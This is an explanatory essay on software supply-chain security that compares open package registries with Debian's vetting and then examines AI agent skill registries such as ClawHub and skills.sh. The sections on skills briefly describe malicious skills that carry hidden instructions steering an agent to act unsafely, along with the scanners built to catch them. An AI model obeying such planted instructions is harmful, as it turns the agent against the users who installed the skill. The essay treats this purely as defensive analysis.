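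AWS also warns of "slopsquatting", in which attackers register package names that AI coding assistants have made up. A developer who follows the assistant's advice, or an agent that installs packages by itself, can then get malware without mistyping a name.

Some malicious packages last much longer than crossenv did. In *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, Arghire (2026) reported on eight npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023.

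### Private names in a public registry

Many companies write packages for their own use and keep them in a private registry. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan demonstrated an attack called dependency confusion, in which a stranger publishes a package on npm, PyPI or RubyGems with the same name as one of these private packages.

Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* explains that the attacker needs to know the private package's name and choose a higher version number. An installer that looks in both the public and private registries may then choose the public package because it appears newer. Willison (2021) pointed out that pip's `--extra-index-url` option makes it behave this way.

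Birsan got into the internal systems of more than 35 companies, including Apple, Microsoft and PayPal, according to MacRumors (2021). Their systems installed his packages automatically, so he did not have to deceive any employee. He was testing for the weakness, and companies paid him over $130,000 for reporting it.

GitHub's main remedy is the npm scope, a prefix such as @mycompany that only one user or organisation can publish under. GitHub advises companies to claim their scope on the public registry even if all their packages are private. A badly configured computer then gets a "not found" error instead of a stranger's code.

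GitHub also warns about private packages that a company has stopped using. If the company deletes one from its registry, and that registry is set to fetch missing packages from npm, an attacker can publish a package on npm under the old name and get it onto any computer that still requests it.

### A new maintainer

A package's owner can hand it to someone else, and users may not notice. Event-stream was a JavaScript library with about two million downloads a week (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*). In 2018 an attacker persuaded its owner to make him a maintainer. On 9 September the attacker published version 3.3.6, which added a dependency called flatmap-stream.

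npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) describes how the malicious code in flatmap-stream worked. It was encrypted in a file that looked like test data, a hiding place that the XZ attacker also used. The key was the description of the program that included the library. Only Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, had the right description, so the code did nothing elsewhere. When Copay's developers built a release, it inserted itself into the app. On users' devices it then looked for accounts with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and sent their private keys to the attacker. Copay confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 contained it.

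On 16 September the attacker published event-stream 4.0.0 without the bad dependency, according to the timeline in Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting flatmap-stream package, versions*. Anyone who read the newest code would not have found it, but projects that accepted only 3.x versions could still receive 3.3.6, which included it. Because the attack had a narrow target, most users were unharmed and had nothing to notice. A user called Ayrton Sparling questioned the odd dependency on 20 November, and npm removed it on 26 November, 78 days after it was added.

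AWS says attackers now publish a useful package, fix its bugs for weeks or months to build trust, and add malicious code only after other projects depend on it.

### Stolen accounts

An attacker can also take over an honest maintainer's account. On 8 September 2025, Josh Junon, known online as Qix, fell for a phishing email about resetting his two-factor login, according to his post reproduced in Infosecurity Magazine's *Open Source Community Thwarts Massive npm Supply Chain Attack*. The attacker used his npm account to publish malicious versions of packages he maintained. Aikido, a security company, counted 18 of them, including debug and chalk. Chalk, which colours text in command-line programs, had about 300 million downloads a week.

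The new version of debug worked exactly like the previous one apart from the added code, according to OSV's *debug@4.4.2 contains malware after npm account takeover* (2025). That code acted only in web browsers, where it replaced the recipient's address with the attacker's when a visitor to an affected website made a cryptocurrency payment.

The malicious versions were available for about two hours. Wiz's *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025) reports that 99 percent of the cloud environments in the security company's data had at least one of the targeted packages before the attack, and that the malicious code appeared in at least 10 percent of them. Wiz says the attacker stole very little and that the main harm was the time companies spent checking their systems.

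Removing a version from npm does not remove any copies stored in companies' private registries. On 13 September the owner of debug published a new version with no changes to the program, so that these registries would serve it instead of the bad one.

AWS has attributed this attack and the one on axios to the same North Korean group, with medium confidence. In both cases, the attackers deceived a trusted maintainer.

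On 9 November 2026, Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum C2* (2026) reported that attackers had used compromised maintainer accounts to publish a malicious version of bee-js. In the agent-framework attack eight days later, PyPI quarantined the first malicious version, blocking downloads, but the attacker uploaded another. Blocking a version is only a temporary fix while the attacker can still publish.

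### Worms

An old npm post on install scripts described how a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, could work on the registry. A malicious script would run on a developer's computer, use her saved login to add itself to her packages, and so reach the computers of the people who installed them. npm said it would detect a spreading worm by monitoring publishing activity and could halt all publishing while it removed infected packages.

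A worm called Shai-Hulud spread this way in September 2025. It stole maintainers' credentials and infected hundreds of packages, according to RedMonk. One was @ctrl/tinycolor, which is downloaded millions of times a week. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warned that the stolen credentials could also give attackers access to victims' cloud services and databases, and advised developers to replace all their credentials. A later version, Shai-Hulud 2.0, spread through projects from Zapier, PostHog and Postman and reached tens of thousands of GitHub repositories.

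Other attacks followed in 2026. Mini Shai-Hulud affected 314 npm packages, according to IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda*, and also reached PyPI. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reported on another variant in August.

Researchers sometimes find these releases very quickly. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that on 8 October 2026 they detected a malicious release of a package from Tensorlake, a cloud service for running AI agents, about 11 minutes after publication. At the package's average of 12,000 downloads a week, it would have been downloaded about 13 times in that period. Cleaning up was more dangerous than usual because cancelling a stolen GitHub token could, under some conditions, cause the malware to wipe the victim's files.

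Another npm worm, called testmetest, went unnoticed for longer. When security researchers found the campaign in October 2026, they at first thought it involved only accounts the attackers owned. JFrog, a software company, then found 42 infected GitHub repositories belonging to 11 genuine owners, with signs of activity going back to July. The malicious files were about 13 megabytes each, too large for GitHub's code search to index, and they seemed almost empty when JFrog's researchers first viewed them through the usual interface.

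### LiteLLM and Telnyx

In March 2026, attackers used stolen access to publish malicious versions of two Python packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx, on PyPI. Programs use LiteLLM to connect to different AI models and Telnyx for telephone services. The malicious versions collected passwords and keys. The attackers had got a publishing token through a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that projects run in their automated builds. Datadog Security Labs dates the attacks to 24 March for LiteLLM and 27 March for Telnyx.

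| | LiteLLM | Telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
| Total time available | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |

During those two and a half hours, people and automated systems downloaded the bad versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,700 a minute, so roughly 260,000 would be normal for a period of that length. From this comparison, PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 percent of installations were not pinned and took the latest version. The estimate assumes that traffic was average that day. The download count can also overstate the number of victims, because a build server that installs the package every hour is counted each time.

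Thirteen users reported LiteLLM through a button that PyPI added in 2024. Reports from a group of trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine of Telnyx, but the process still took longer than it did for LiteLLM, perhaps because Telnyx is less popular and fewer people were looking at it.

PyPI says that most malware on the registry arrives in new packages that attackers either give lookalike names or plan to persuade people to install. But LiteLLM and Telnyx already had many users, whose systems installed the malicious code as a routine update. The attackers could then use the credentials it stole to compromise more packages.

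### How these attacks would have fared in Debian

The table shows what would probably have happened if each attacker had tried to reach Debian's users, or if Debian had carried the affected package.

| Attack | Time available | Likely result in Debian |
|---|---|---|
| Crossenv (lookalike name) | 13 days | Stopped by the need for a sponsor and a reviewer |
| Birsan's packages (private names) | Research test | Stopped, unless the user had added an outside repository |
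| Event-stream (new maintainer) | 78 days | Delayed, and perhaps stopped when a reviewer saw the new dependency |
| Chalk and debug (stolen account) | About 2 hours | Delayed until npm had removed them |
| Shai-Hulud (worm) | Varied by package | Could not spread with npm logins, but a maintainer might import an infected version |
| LiteLLM and Telnyx (stolen token) | 2.5 and 3.7 hours | Delayed until PyPI had quarantined them |

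Debian's control over who may upload would stop the attacks that rely on names. To publish crossenv in Debian, hacktask would have needed a Developer to sponsor it and a reviewer to accept it from the NEW queue. The same rules prevent a stranger from claiming a company's private package name. But if a user adds an outside repository to apt, apt normally installs the highest version available from either. Whoever runs the outside repository could then replace one of Debian's own packages by publishing a higher version.

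Event-stream is the hardest case to judge. The attacker controlled the upstream project, as in the XZ attack, but Debian would normally have had to add flatmap-stream as a new package, which requires manual review. A reviewer might have rejected the package because its unreadable code came without source. If the package had passed, the wait of up to ten days before it entered testing would not have helped, because nobody questioned the dependency for more than two months. Stable users would have been safe unless Debian had frozen a release during that time.

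The attacks on chalk, debug, LiteLLM and Telnyx were over within hours. For the malware to reach Debian, a maintainer would have had to notice the new version, package it and upload it in that time, and testing would have added at least two more days. As with XZ, the delay helps only because other people run the bad version first. Debian might also have avoided the LiteLLM malware by building the package from the project's public source code, which did not match the published package, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog. But if the maintainer had started from the archive on PyPI, Debian would have received the malware too.

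A worm like Shai-Hulud could not upload to Debian with a stolen npm token, because Debian requires a Developer's or Maintainer's signing key. But Debian packages run scripts with full administrator rights during installation, so a worm that stole a Developer's key could spread there too.

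## What have open registries taken over from distributions?

Open registries and the programs that install packages from them have changed a good deal since 2024. Some changes make it harder to publish under someone else's name. Others delay new releases or select which ones reach users, which is closer to what Debian does.

### The comparison with Debian unstable

Andrew Nesbitt, who writes about package managers, argued in May 2026 that installing a package from npm or PyPI is structurally the same as installing one from Debian unstable. In both, users can install a new version before anyone has tested or approved it. But Debian users have to choose unstable, and they know that things break there. npm and PyPI offer only the equivalent of unstable, and companies build finished products from it. Nesbitt doubts that many teams would do so if the registries labelled it as plainly as Debian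 labels unstable.

His explanation is that a distribution must produce an operating system that works as a whole. Somebody has to test the packages together, and that person can also hold one back. Registries left this job to each project and its lockfile, so nobody at the registry had a reason to set up a testing stage.

The comparison is right about timing, but it understates the difference in who can publish, since Debian vets its uploaders. William Woodruff, the main advocate of cooldowns, made a similar point on the programming forum Lobsters, in the discussion of *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*. Because anyone can publish on PyPI, attackers can target far more passwords, tokens and badly protected build systems than in a distribution with a fixed set of trusted uploaders.

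However, the comparison is too harsh on projects with lockfiles. A computer that follows unstable takes new versions at every upgrade, and a lockfile prevents this. If PyPI's estimate for LiteLLM is typical, the comparison fits about half of a popular package's installations.

npm has also added a small gate since Nesbitt wrote. Since July 2026 it has scanned each new version before anyone can install it, which typically takes about five minutes and sometimes 15 or more, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). npm may then release the version, block it, or hold it for a person to review. Few distributions scan for malware at all, so here the registry has gone further than its model. The scan's early record is poor, though. In September Aikido found four packages on npm that carried a worm's malicious file, byte for byte the same as in an attack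 in May. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* quotes Aikido's Charlie Eriksen, who called such a match "a lookup, not a hard problem".

### Who published it

Many of the early reforms concerned publishers' accounts. When attackers took over the npm packages ua-parser-js, coa and rc in 2021, GitHub (2021) noted that some account takeovers involved accounts without two-factor authentication. But two-factor rules like PyPI's do not help when a build server publishes with a stored token, because anyone who copies the token can use it.

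Trusted publishing, which npm made generally available in July 2025, lets maintainers publish without a stored token. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository, and which automated build within it, may publish the package. When that build runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of its identity, and npm exchanges the statement for a credential that expires within minutes and is useless to anyone who steals it after that.

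Registries have also restricted the remaining tokens. GitHub abolished npm's long-lived "classic" tokens, according to *NPM registry sets stage for more secure package publishing*. NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET, cut the lifetime of its keys from 365 days to 30. npm still has tokens that skip the second proof of identity, but GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) says that from around January 2027 they will only be able to put a version in npm's staging queue, where a maintainer must approve it. Projects can already limit their trusted builds in the same way, so that someone who takes over the build can queue a release but not publish it. GitHub leaves staging optional for now.

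Two other changes limit what an attacker can do with an old package. A release on PyPI can consist of several files, for different computers or versions of Python. Since July 2026, PyPI has refused new files for any release more than fourteen days old, so an attacker can no longer add a malicious file to a version that people have trusted for years. This means authors must publish a new release to support a new version of Python. PyPI's analysis, cited in *For sixteen years, npm install executed arbitrary code shipped by any*, found that this affected 56 of the 15,000 most downloaded projects. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the AUR, Arch's open collection, has stopped letting users adopt abandoned packages after two takeovers.

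A release made through trusted publishing also carries a provenance record. An installer that requires a record from the right repository would refuse a file that a thief had built elsewhere and uploaded with a stolen token. But the record does not prove that the repository is free of malicious code or that the right person controls the repository.

In September 2026 an attacker gained write access to the main branch of @dforge-core/dforge-mcp, an npm package, and altered its build instructions so that a change to that branch would publish a release without anyone's approval. The malicious version remained the latest for about 35 minutes, and its provenance was valid and accurately named the attacker's commit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that the security company CloudSEK found no flaw in npm or GitHub; being able to change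 the code was enough to publish the package.

npm itself also had a weakness. It recorded a trusted repository by its name, not by the permanent number GitHub gives it. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could register the old name, add a build file with the right filename and publish the package, again with valid provenance. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reported that researchers at Bloom Security had counted more than 1,500 packages open to this attack. The researchers demonstrated it on their own package, and nobody knows whether an attacker used it. In October GitHub announced that new arrangements would expire after 48 hours if unused, and that the first successful release would tie the package to the repository's permanent identity.

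Unlike Debian's membership process, these measures don't vet the publisher, so a well-protected account may still belong to a stranger.

### Delay and selection

Cooldowns copy Debian's waiting period, but each installer applies its own. The table, drawn from Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026), shows when the main installers first let users set a rolling minimum package age, such as seven days.

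| Installer | Language | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| pnpm | JavaScript | 10.16 | September 2025 |
| Yarn | JavaScript | 4.10.0 | September 2025 |
| Bun | JavaScript | 1.3 | October 2025 |
| uv | Python | 0.9.17 | December 2025 |
| npm | JavaScript | 11.10.0 | February 2026 |
| pip | Python | 26.1 | April 2026 |
| Bundler | Ruby | 4.0.13 | June 2026 |

Rust's installer, Cargo, is also due to add cooldowns in version 1.100, according to Security and stuff's *Dependency cooldowns in rust* (2026). Developers were still discussing the idea for Go, PHP's Composer and Dart when Nesbitt last updated his survey, and he found no discussion for Maven, Gradle or Swift. The speed of adoption depended partly on whether registries already gave installers the publication time of each version. npm and PyPI did, so pnpm, uv and pip could add cooldowns without any change to the registry.

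Programs that propose updates have cooldowns too. GitHub's Dependabot added an optional one in July 2025 and made a three-day cooldown the default a year later, as Willison (2026) noted. Snyk's update service waits 21 days, and users cannot change that. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, delays automatic extension updates by two hours, but exempts publishers such as Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI.

Few projects had chosen a cooldown before it became the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects from July 2025 to April 2026 and found that 135 of them, about 9 percent, had adopted one. Of the general delays these projects set, 64.3 percent were seven days. Of the 75 adoptions made only for security, 43 followed a warning from a program that checks a project's settings. One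 such program, zizmor, flags any delay under seven days by default, so projects may have chosen seven days more because of the checkers than through their own reasoning.

Companies can delay new packages for everyone by routing downloads through their own server. Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, described a server that refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days. Those he looked at were all normal releases that were too new. GitHub announced a similar service for npm in October 2026. Help Net Security's *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026) explained that the service can block known malware, critical vulnerabilities and brand-new versions, and that a company can set its own waiting period. The rule also covers AI coding agents, which Bloom estimates install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's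 computer, usually without a review. Larger companies often go further and, much as Debian does, move packages through development, staging and production collections, with a scan and a waiting period before each step.

Two public projects have built the controls into the index itself. One is gem.coop, a community-run server for Ruby packages, which offers a second address that holds back new versions for 48 hours. Any version of Bundler can use this address because it works like any other gem server. In late 2026 it was still a beta service with known bugs.

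Haskell's Stackage is much older and more ambitious. It publishes nightly and long-term snapshots of Hackage, the Haskell language's open registry, where anyone can publish. Each snapshot is a fixed set of package versions chosen to work together. The Haskell build tool stack has used these snapshots by default for more than ten years. Their purpose was compatibility, since Haskell's strict checks make mismatched packages hard to combine. A curated collection can therefore sit on top of an open registry, but Haskell users had an everyday reason to want one.

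npm has also changed what an installation may do. Since version 12, released in July 2026, it does not run a dependency's install scripts unless the project has put that package on a list of exceptions. It also refuses dependencies fetched from git unless somebody allows them. A package from git can contain a settings file that makes npm run a program of the attacker's choice even when scripts are off, according to GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026). This makes running a script a separate decision from installing a package. It would not have stopped the attack on dforge-mcp, whose malicious code ran only when somebody started the program.

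### How much a week prevents

Woodruff based his case for cooldowns, published in November 2025, on ten prominent attacks from the previous two years, including those on XZ and on chalk and debug. He found that eight of the ten were discovered less than a week after they began, so he recommended a seven-day cooldown and estimated, as Brockmeier reported, that it would reduce exposure by 80 to 90 percent.

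The lower figure is eight out of ten. The sample is small and contains only attacks that were found and became well known. Woodruff made the claim about conspicuous, widespread attacks, for which it is plausible. It is less plausible for a patient attacker who controls the project. A participant in the Lobsters discussion of Woodruff's post, *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, guessed that there are about ten compromised packages for every malicious maintainer, but a malicious maintainer is under no time pressure.

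Suppose a build server has no lockfile and every hour installs the newest version of a package that its settings allow. Three malicious versions are published at different times. The first is live for three hours, roughly as long as the axios compromise lasted before its discovery, according to Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns*. The second is live for five days, a duration invented for this example. The third is live for 34 days, like the XZ backdoor. The table shows how long the server could install each version.

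| Waiting period | Live 3 hours | Live 5 days | Live 34 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 hours | 5 days | 34 days |
| 2 hours (VS Code extensions) | 1 hour | 4 days 22 hours | 33 days 22 hours |
| 48 hours (gem.coop) | Never | 3 days | 32 days |
| 3 days (Dependabot's default) | Never | 2 days | 31 days |
| 7 days | Never | Never | 27 days |
| 21 days (Snyk) | Never | Never | 13 days |

The seven-day cooldown blocks the versions discovered after three hours and five days. It admits the 34-day version on the seventh day, and the remaining 27 days of exposure are hardly better than 34, since a single installation is enough to steal the server's passwords. So a cooldown helps only if it is longer than the time to discovery. That favours a week over Dependabot's three days, although XZ went undiscovered for longer than any waiting period most programmers would accept.

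A cooldown also works only when malicious code arrives as a new version. Schneider (2026) warns in *Dependency cooldowns* that attackers have redirected existing version tags to malicious code, in which case the version number is one the installer already accepts. Git dates can also make a new release look old. For shared build steps on GitHub, Dependabot counts from the date of the tagged commit, so a commit made 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day check.

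### Cooldowns or upload queues

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects to cooldowns partly on moral grounds. A cooldown works because other people install the bad version first, and most of them did not volunteer. They include whoever ran "pip install litellm" while a bad version was available.

He also objects to the duplicated work, since every installer has to build the feature and every project has to switch it on. The settings have at least fourteen names, by Nesbitt's count, and mistakes are easy to miss. Tanaka and colleagues found a project that had written "default" where Dependabot expected "default-days", and so had no delay. An old version of pnpm likewise ignored the setting during an attack on Nx, a build tool. Both npm 12 and pnpm 12 now stop with an error if they do not recognise a setting. Even a correct project setting does not protect a developer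 who installs something outside the project.

Paterson proposes that the registry hold every new version for a few days, so that a single delay covers all users. During the wait, scanners could check the version, the registry could show the public what had changed, and volunteers could try it out. The registry would also notify all the project's maintainers, so the owner of a stolen credential would learn of any release made with it. He suggests that registries could pay for the work by charging companies for faster reviews.

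Woodruff replied on Lobsters that cooldown users depend mainly on security companies, which profit from finding malware quickly, rather than on other programmers falling victim first. He cited LiteLLM as an attack that scanning companies had found without needing victims. The evidence is more mixed. Users' reports led PyPI to quarantine LiteLLM, though some of those users may have been researchers, and no scanner found the XZ backdoor. Cooldowns harm nobody when scanners find the malware, but if only use reveals it, a cooldown adopted by everyone would also delay its discovery.

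Both men agree that a queue is the better design. Woodruff doubts that registries can run one, because their staff would have to decide which releases may skip the wait. That takes labor and new standards, which a project like Python is not organised to supply quickly. Paterson answered that Debian has managed for decades on what he assumes is a much smaller budget than npm's. But Debian's members had agreed to its rules before they could upload, while a registry would have to impose a queue on publishers who are used to instant release. One LWN reader described a queue as a cooldown that the server applies by default, so the impatient have to opt out.

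npm's five-minute scan makes the political obstacle look smaller than Woodruff feared, because GitHub imposed a delay on all publishers and took on the manual review of suspicious packages. Still, people need hours or days to report a bad release. When Brockmeier wrote in April 2026, PyPI had announced no plans for a queue.

### Fixes that cannot wait

Any delay also holds back security fixes. Once a fix is public, attackers can compare the old and new code, with a language model's help, and work out how to attack everyone who has not updated. The danger depends on the flaw and the target. One LWN reader imagined attackers who can probe only 1 percent of sites a day. They would reach about 7 percent during a week's cooldown, though a valuable target would be among the first. For a flaw that a worm can exploit within minutes, a week's delay is far too long.

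Attackers could use any faster release route that publishers opened for themselves. Debian's security team controls its separate archive and can write a fix itself, whereas npm and PyPI users normally have to wait for the package's publisher to fix it, which is one reason each new release seems so urgent.

Installers have partly replaced the review that a distribution's security team gives urgent fixes. Dependabot's security updates skip its cooldown, and Hex, the installer for the Elixir language, lifts the delay if the version a project already uses has a published security warning. The exception depends on a known flaw in the old version rather than the publisher's claim about the new one. But nobody has to read the new version first, as Debian's security team would. LWN readers disagreed about how safe this is. One pointed out that anybody can request a CVE, the standard public record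 of a security flaw, and another replied that an attacker would be unlikely to want to draw attention to a malicious release that way.

Many installers also let users list packages that skip the wait, but those packages then have no protection if someone takes them over. Cargo has no such list. Instead, a user who needs a new version requests it by its exact number, and Cargo records the choice in the lockfile. The exception covers only that version, so if someone later takes over the package, their releases still have to wait.

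## Which of the two models do public skill ecosystems follow?

Public skill registries opened after npm and PyPI had begun to borrow delays and checks from Linux distributions, so the people who built them could have copied either model or mixed the two. Six questions bring out what they chose:

- Who may publish?
- Who or what examines a skill before users can find it?
- How soon can agents install a new version?
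- Who controls a skill's name?
- Can the files behind a name and version change later?
- What happens when somebody withdraws a skill?

Package registries can be grouped as reviewed, unreviewed or moderated, according to how packages are examined before publication. In a reviewed registry, such as Debian, Fedora or Homebrew (a software collection mostly for Macs), people look at a package before it appears, although few such projects read all the source code. In an unreviewed registry, such as PyPI, a package is public as soon as its author uploads it. A moderated registry accepts uploads from anybody but checks them first. Chocolatey, a collection of Windows programs, uses automatic checks, a VirusTotal scan and human moderators. npm joined this group with its July 2026 malware scan.

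Registries also differ in whether they hold the files, as Debian, npm and PyPI do. The Go programming language has no registry that authors upload to. A Go package's name is the address of its source code, often on GitHub. Google runs a server that keeps copies of these packages and a public log of their hashes, so Go's tools can detect when an author changes a version after release. Most skill catalogues also send users to GitHub but have no such log.

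### ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. Its registry, ClawHub, stores the files of each skill and gives every release a version number, as npm does.

In early February 2026, ClawHub accepted skills from anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old. Its operators expected this limit to slow abuse without keeping out honest publishers. They later raised it to 14 days, according to an error message quoted in a user's guide to publishing on ClawHub. The release notes for ClawHub's *0.19.0* (2026) show that the registry was still checking account ages in June, looking accounts up by GitHub's permanent number instead of by name. An age limit is weak vetting because an attacker can create GitHub accounts in advance or steal an old one, whereas a Debian applicant needs months of work and somebody to vouch for her.

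According to OpenClaw's *CLI*, a May 2026 guide to ClawHub's command-line tool, publishing a skill releases it under MIT-0, a licence that lets anyone reuse the files without giving credit. This settles in advance the licensing question that takes up much of Debian's review, unless the publisher had no right to release the files.

OpenClaw announced VirusTotal scanning on 7 February 2026, according to the hosting site OneClickClaw. Unit 42 traces the decision to early malicious campaigns on the ClawHub registry. As OpenClaw described it, ClawHub packed each published skill into a ZIP file and calculated its hash. ClawHub used VirusTotal's existing analysis of that file if there was one, and otherwise uploaded the file for a new analysis. Code Insight, a VirusTotal tool based on Google's Gemini model, read SKILL.md and any scripts it referred to. It checked for code that downloads and runs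 other code, access to sensitive data, and instructions that might lead an agent to act unsafely.

ClawHub scanned skills in the background after publication and rescanned all active skills every day. It automatically approved skills that Code Insight judged benign, left suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocked downloads of malicious ones. A person became involved only if a publisher wrote in to dispute a verdict. OpenClaw called the scan "not a silver bullet", because an ordinary English instruction telling an agent to do harm will not match a virus signature.

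ClawHub has since changed both the scanners and the timing. An intermediate version of the documentation described VirusTotal's results as telemetry that did not replace OpenClaw's own analysis. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* shows that by late November 2026, the audit page for a skill had three parts, none of them from VirusTotal. One is SkillSpector, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA. Another is A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent that looks for weaknesses in agent instructions. The third is a risk analysis by ClawScan, OpenClaw's own system, which uses a language model to weigh the scanners' findings together with the skill itself.

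ClawScan mainly compares a skill's description with the access it requests. Receipt-table, the invented skill for expense claims, would fit its description if it read PDF files and ran one Python script. A request for the password to a company's cloud servers would not fit, though it could be reasonable for a skill that deploys software.

ClawHub publishes two ratings that are easy to confuse. The risk level (low, medium or high) describes how much damage a skill could do with the access it needs, even when it works as intended. The audit status (Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious) indicates how the user should react. For example, OpenClaw says a skill for publishing content might get "Review" with medium risk because it can act through the user's account, although nobody suspects it of being malicious.

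ClawHub now checks skills before release. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, it first confirms that the publisher's token is valid for the chosen owner and that the metadata, name, version and files are in order. It then marks the release as pending and keeps it out of search and installation until the security checks pass. If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or take too long, the release never becomes public. ClawHub's *Skill Publish Guide*, written by a user, says the wait is usually a few minutes, which is about as long as npm's scan takes.

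ClawHub rejects any skill that contains compiled Python files, a rule that resembles Debian's ban on generated files without source. The current version of ClawHub's scanner, A.I.G, cannot inspect these files, so the rule will apply until Tencent fixes the problem. Debian's ban instead protects users' right to edit the software.

### Installing from ClawHub

The protection also depends on the program that installs the skill. Suppose a publisher called Alice has receipt-table on ClawHub and in a GitHub repository of its own. According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, a user can install it in several ways with nearly the same command:

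| Address the user types | What OpenClaw installs | Check by ClawHub |
|---|---|---|
| `@alice/receipt-table` | The release stored on ClawHub | Scanned before release |
| `skills-sh:alice/receipt-table/receipt-table` | One GitHub commit that ClawHub has recorded for a listing on skills.sh, another catalogue | None; marked "Not scanned by ClawHub" |
| `git:alice/receipt-table` | A copy of the repository | None |

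For a git address, OpenClaw checks only that it can load the SKILL.md file. A user can therefore switch between a moderated registry, an index with fixed commits and a stranger's repository by changing a few characters, perhaps without noticing.

OpenClaw refuses to install a community release that ClawHub has marked as malicious or blocked. If the release's status is "Review", OpenClaw prints a summary and a link, then continues installing. In an automatic installation, perhaps nobody reads the summary. The check doesn't apply to official publishers or to skills that come with OpenClaw. This exemption, like VS Code's for a few large publishers, relies on known publishers' accounts being secure, but the accounts of several well-known npm maintainers were not.

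Somebody who runs OpenClaw for others can add a policy that allows, warns about or blocks installations. After a warning, the user has to type a confirmation that includes the skill's name, and OpenClaw then runs the policy again before installing. Automatic installations stop at a warning because they cannot confirm it. This lets an employer add its own approval on top of ClawHub's.

### Withdrawal and repair on ClawHub

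Any signed-in user can report a skill. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub can then hide or quarantine a listing, ban the publisher's account or cancel its tokens. It can also put a whole publisher on hold, which hides new releases from the start. Every day, software looks for publishers whose behaviour suggests abuse and may warn them automatically. If the signs remain after the warning's deadline, it may act against the account without a person's decision.

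OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* lists malware, fraud, hundreds of nearly identical listings and artificially inflated download counts as things that can lead to removal. It also bans some installation methods, such as commands that download a script and immediately run it without giving users an easy way to review it. These rules go further than PyPI's format checks, and staff can enforce them after publication without reading every skill first.

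However, ClawHub doesn't repair skills. It tells users who find a weakness in a skill to contact the skill's publisher. In Debian, another volunteer can adopt a neglected package, and the security team can write a fix itself. If Alice stops maintaining receipt-table, ClawHub's staff can hide it, but nobody has the job of making it work safely again.

### skills.sh and SkillsMP

Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs skills.sh, an index of every public skill that people install with Vercel's command-line tool. The index ranks skills by number of installations, counted from users who have agreed to share that data. An author doesn't apply for a listing or need a skills.sh account. A skill in a public repository can appear in the index once somebody installs it with the tool, so the first user has presumably installed it before anyone has audited it.

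This method allows fast growth. The index had a little over 60,000 skills when Vercel introduced security audits, and *The skills.sh API is now available* (Qu, 2026) reported more than 600,000 in June 2026. That is more than eight times the number of packages in Debian 13.

Three security companies do the audits. According to skills.sh's *Auditing Skills*, Gen looks for harmful commands, data theft and hidden instructions to the agent. Socket checks dependencies, and Snyk checks how skills handle passwords and outside content. Each company rates a skill Pass, Warn or Fail. skills.sh removes a skill from the index only if it fails every audit, so a skill that fails two of the three can stay listed.

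Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* says that the site hides skills flagged as malicious from its rankings and search results. Anyone with a direct link can still open a flagged skill's page, which shows a warning. Since version 1.4.0, Vercel's tool has also shown the audit results before it installs a skill. In effect, the audits serve as advice to users, who decide whether to approve a skill. skills.sh's *Documentation* asks users to review skills and use their own judgment, because Vercel cannot guarantee the quality or security of each one.

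The files stay on GitHub, so the author can change them after an audit. To find updates, Vercel's tool compares its record of the installed folder with the current state of the branch on GitHub (Mintlify's *Update System*). The tool also creates a lock file for each project, which teams can share and which lists each skill's source and a hash of its contents (Mintlify's *Lock Files*). But the lock file doesn't record the commit, according to the documentation for skiletto, a rival tool that imports lock files, so skiletto has to take the newest version on the main branch. A colleague can use the hash to detect that she has received different files, but not to find the original ones.

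Other installers close this gap. Rosie, a tool from the makers of the Astro web framework, records the commit for every skill and whether the user pinned it or wants updates. GitHub's skill command can also pin skills. Whether a skill from skills.sh has fixed contents therefore depends on which installer the user chooses.

An author who wants a listing corrected or hidden proposes the change in the tool's public repository. Users report malicious skills through Vercel's security process (skills.sh). Vercel controls only the listing, so the skill's own repository remains on GitHub, and anyone who knows its address can still install from it.

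SkillsMP has even less to do with authors. *Capstone*, a lesson from an online course in February 2026, reports that the site automatically gathers skills from GitHub repositories with at least two stars, and counted more than 25,000 skills there. A star is a bookmark that any GitHub user can give, so an author with two friends or two spare accounts can meet the condition. The star rule removes abandoned experiments but provides very little evidence that the files are safe.

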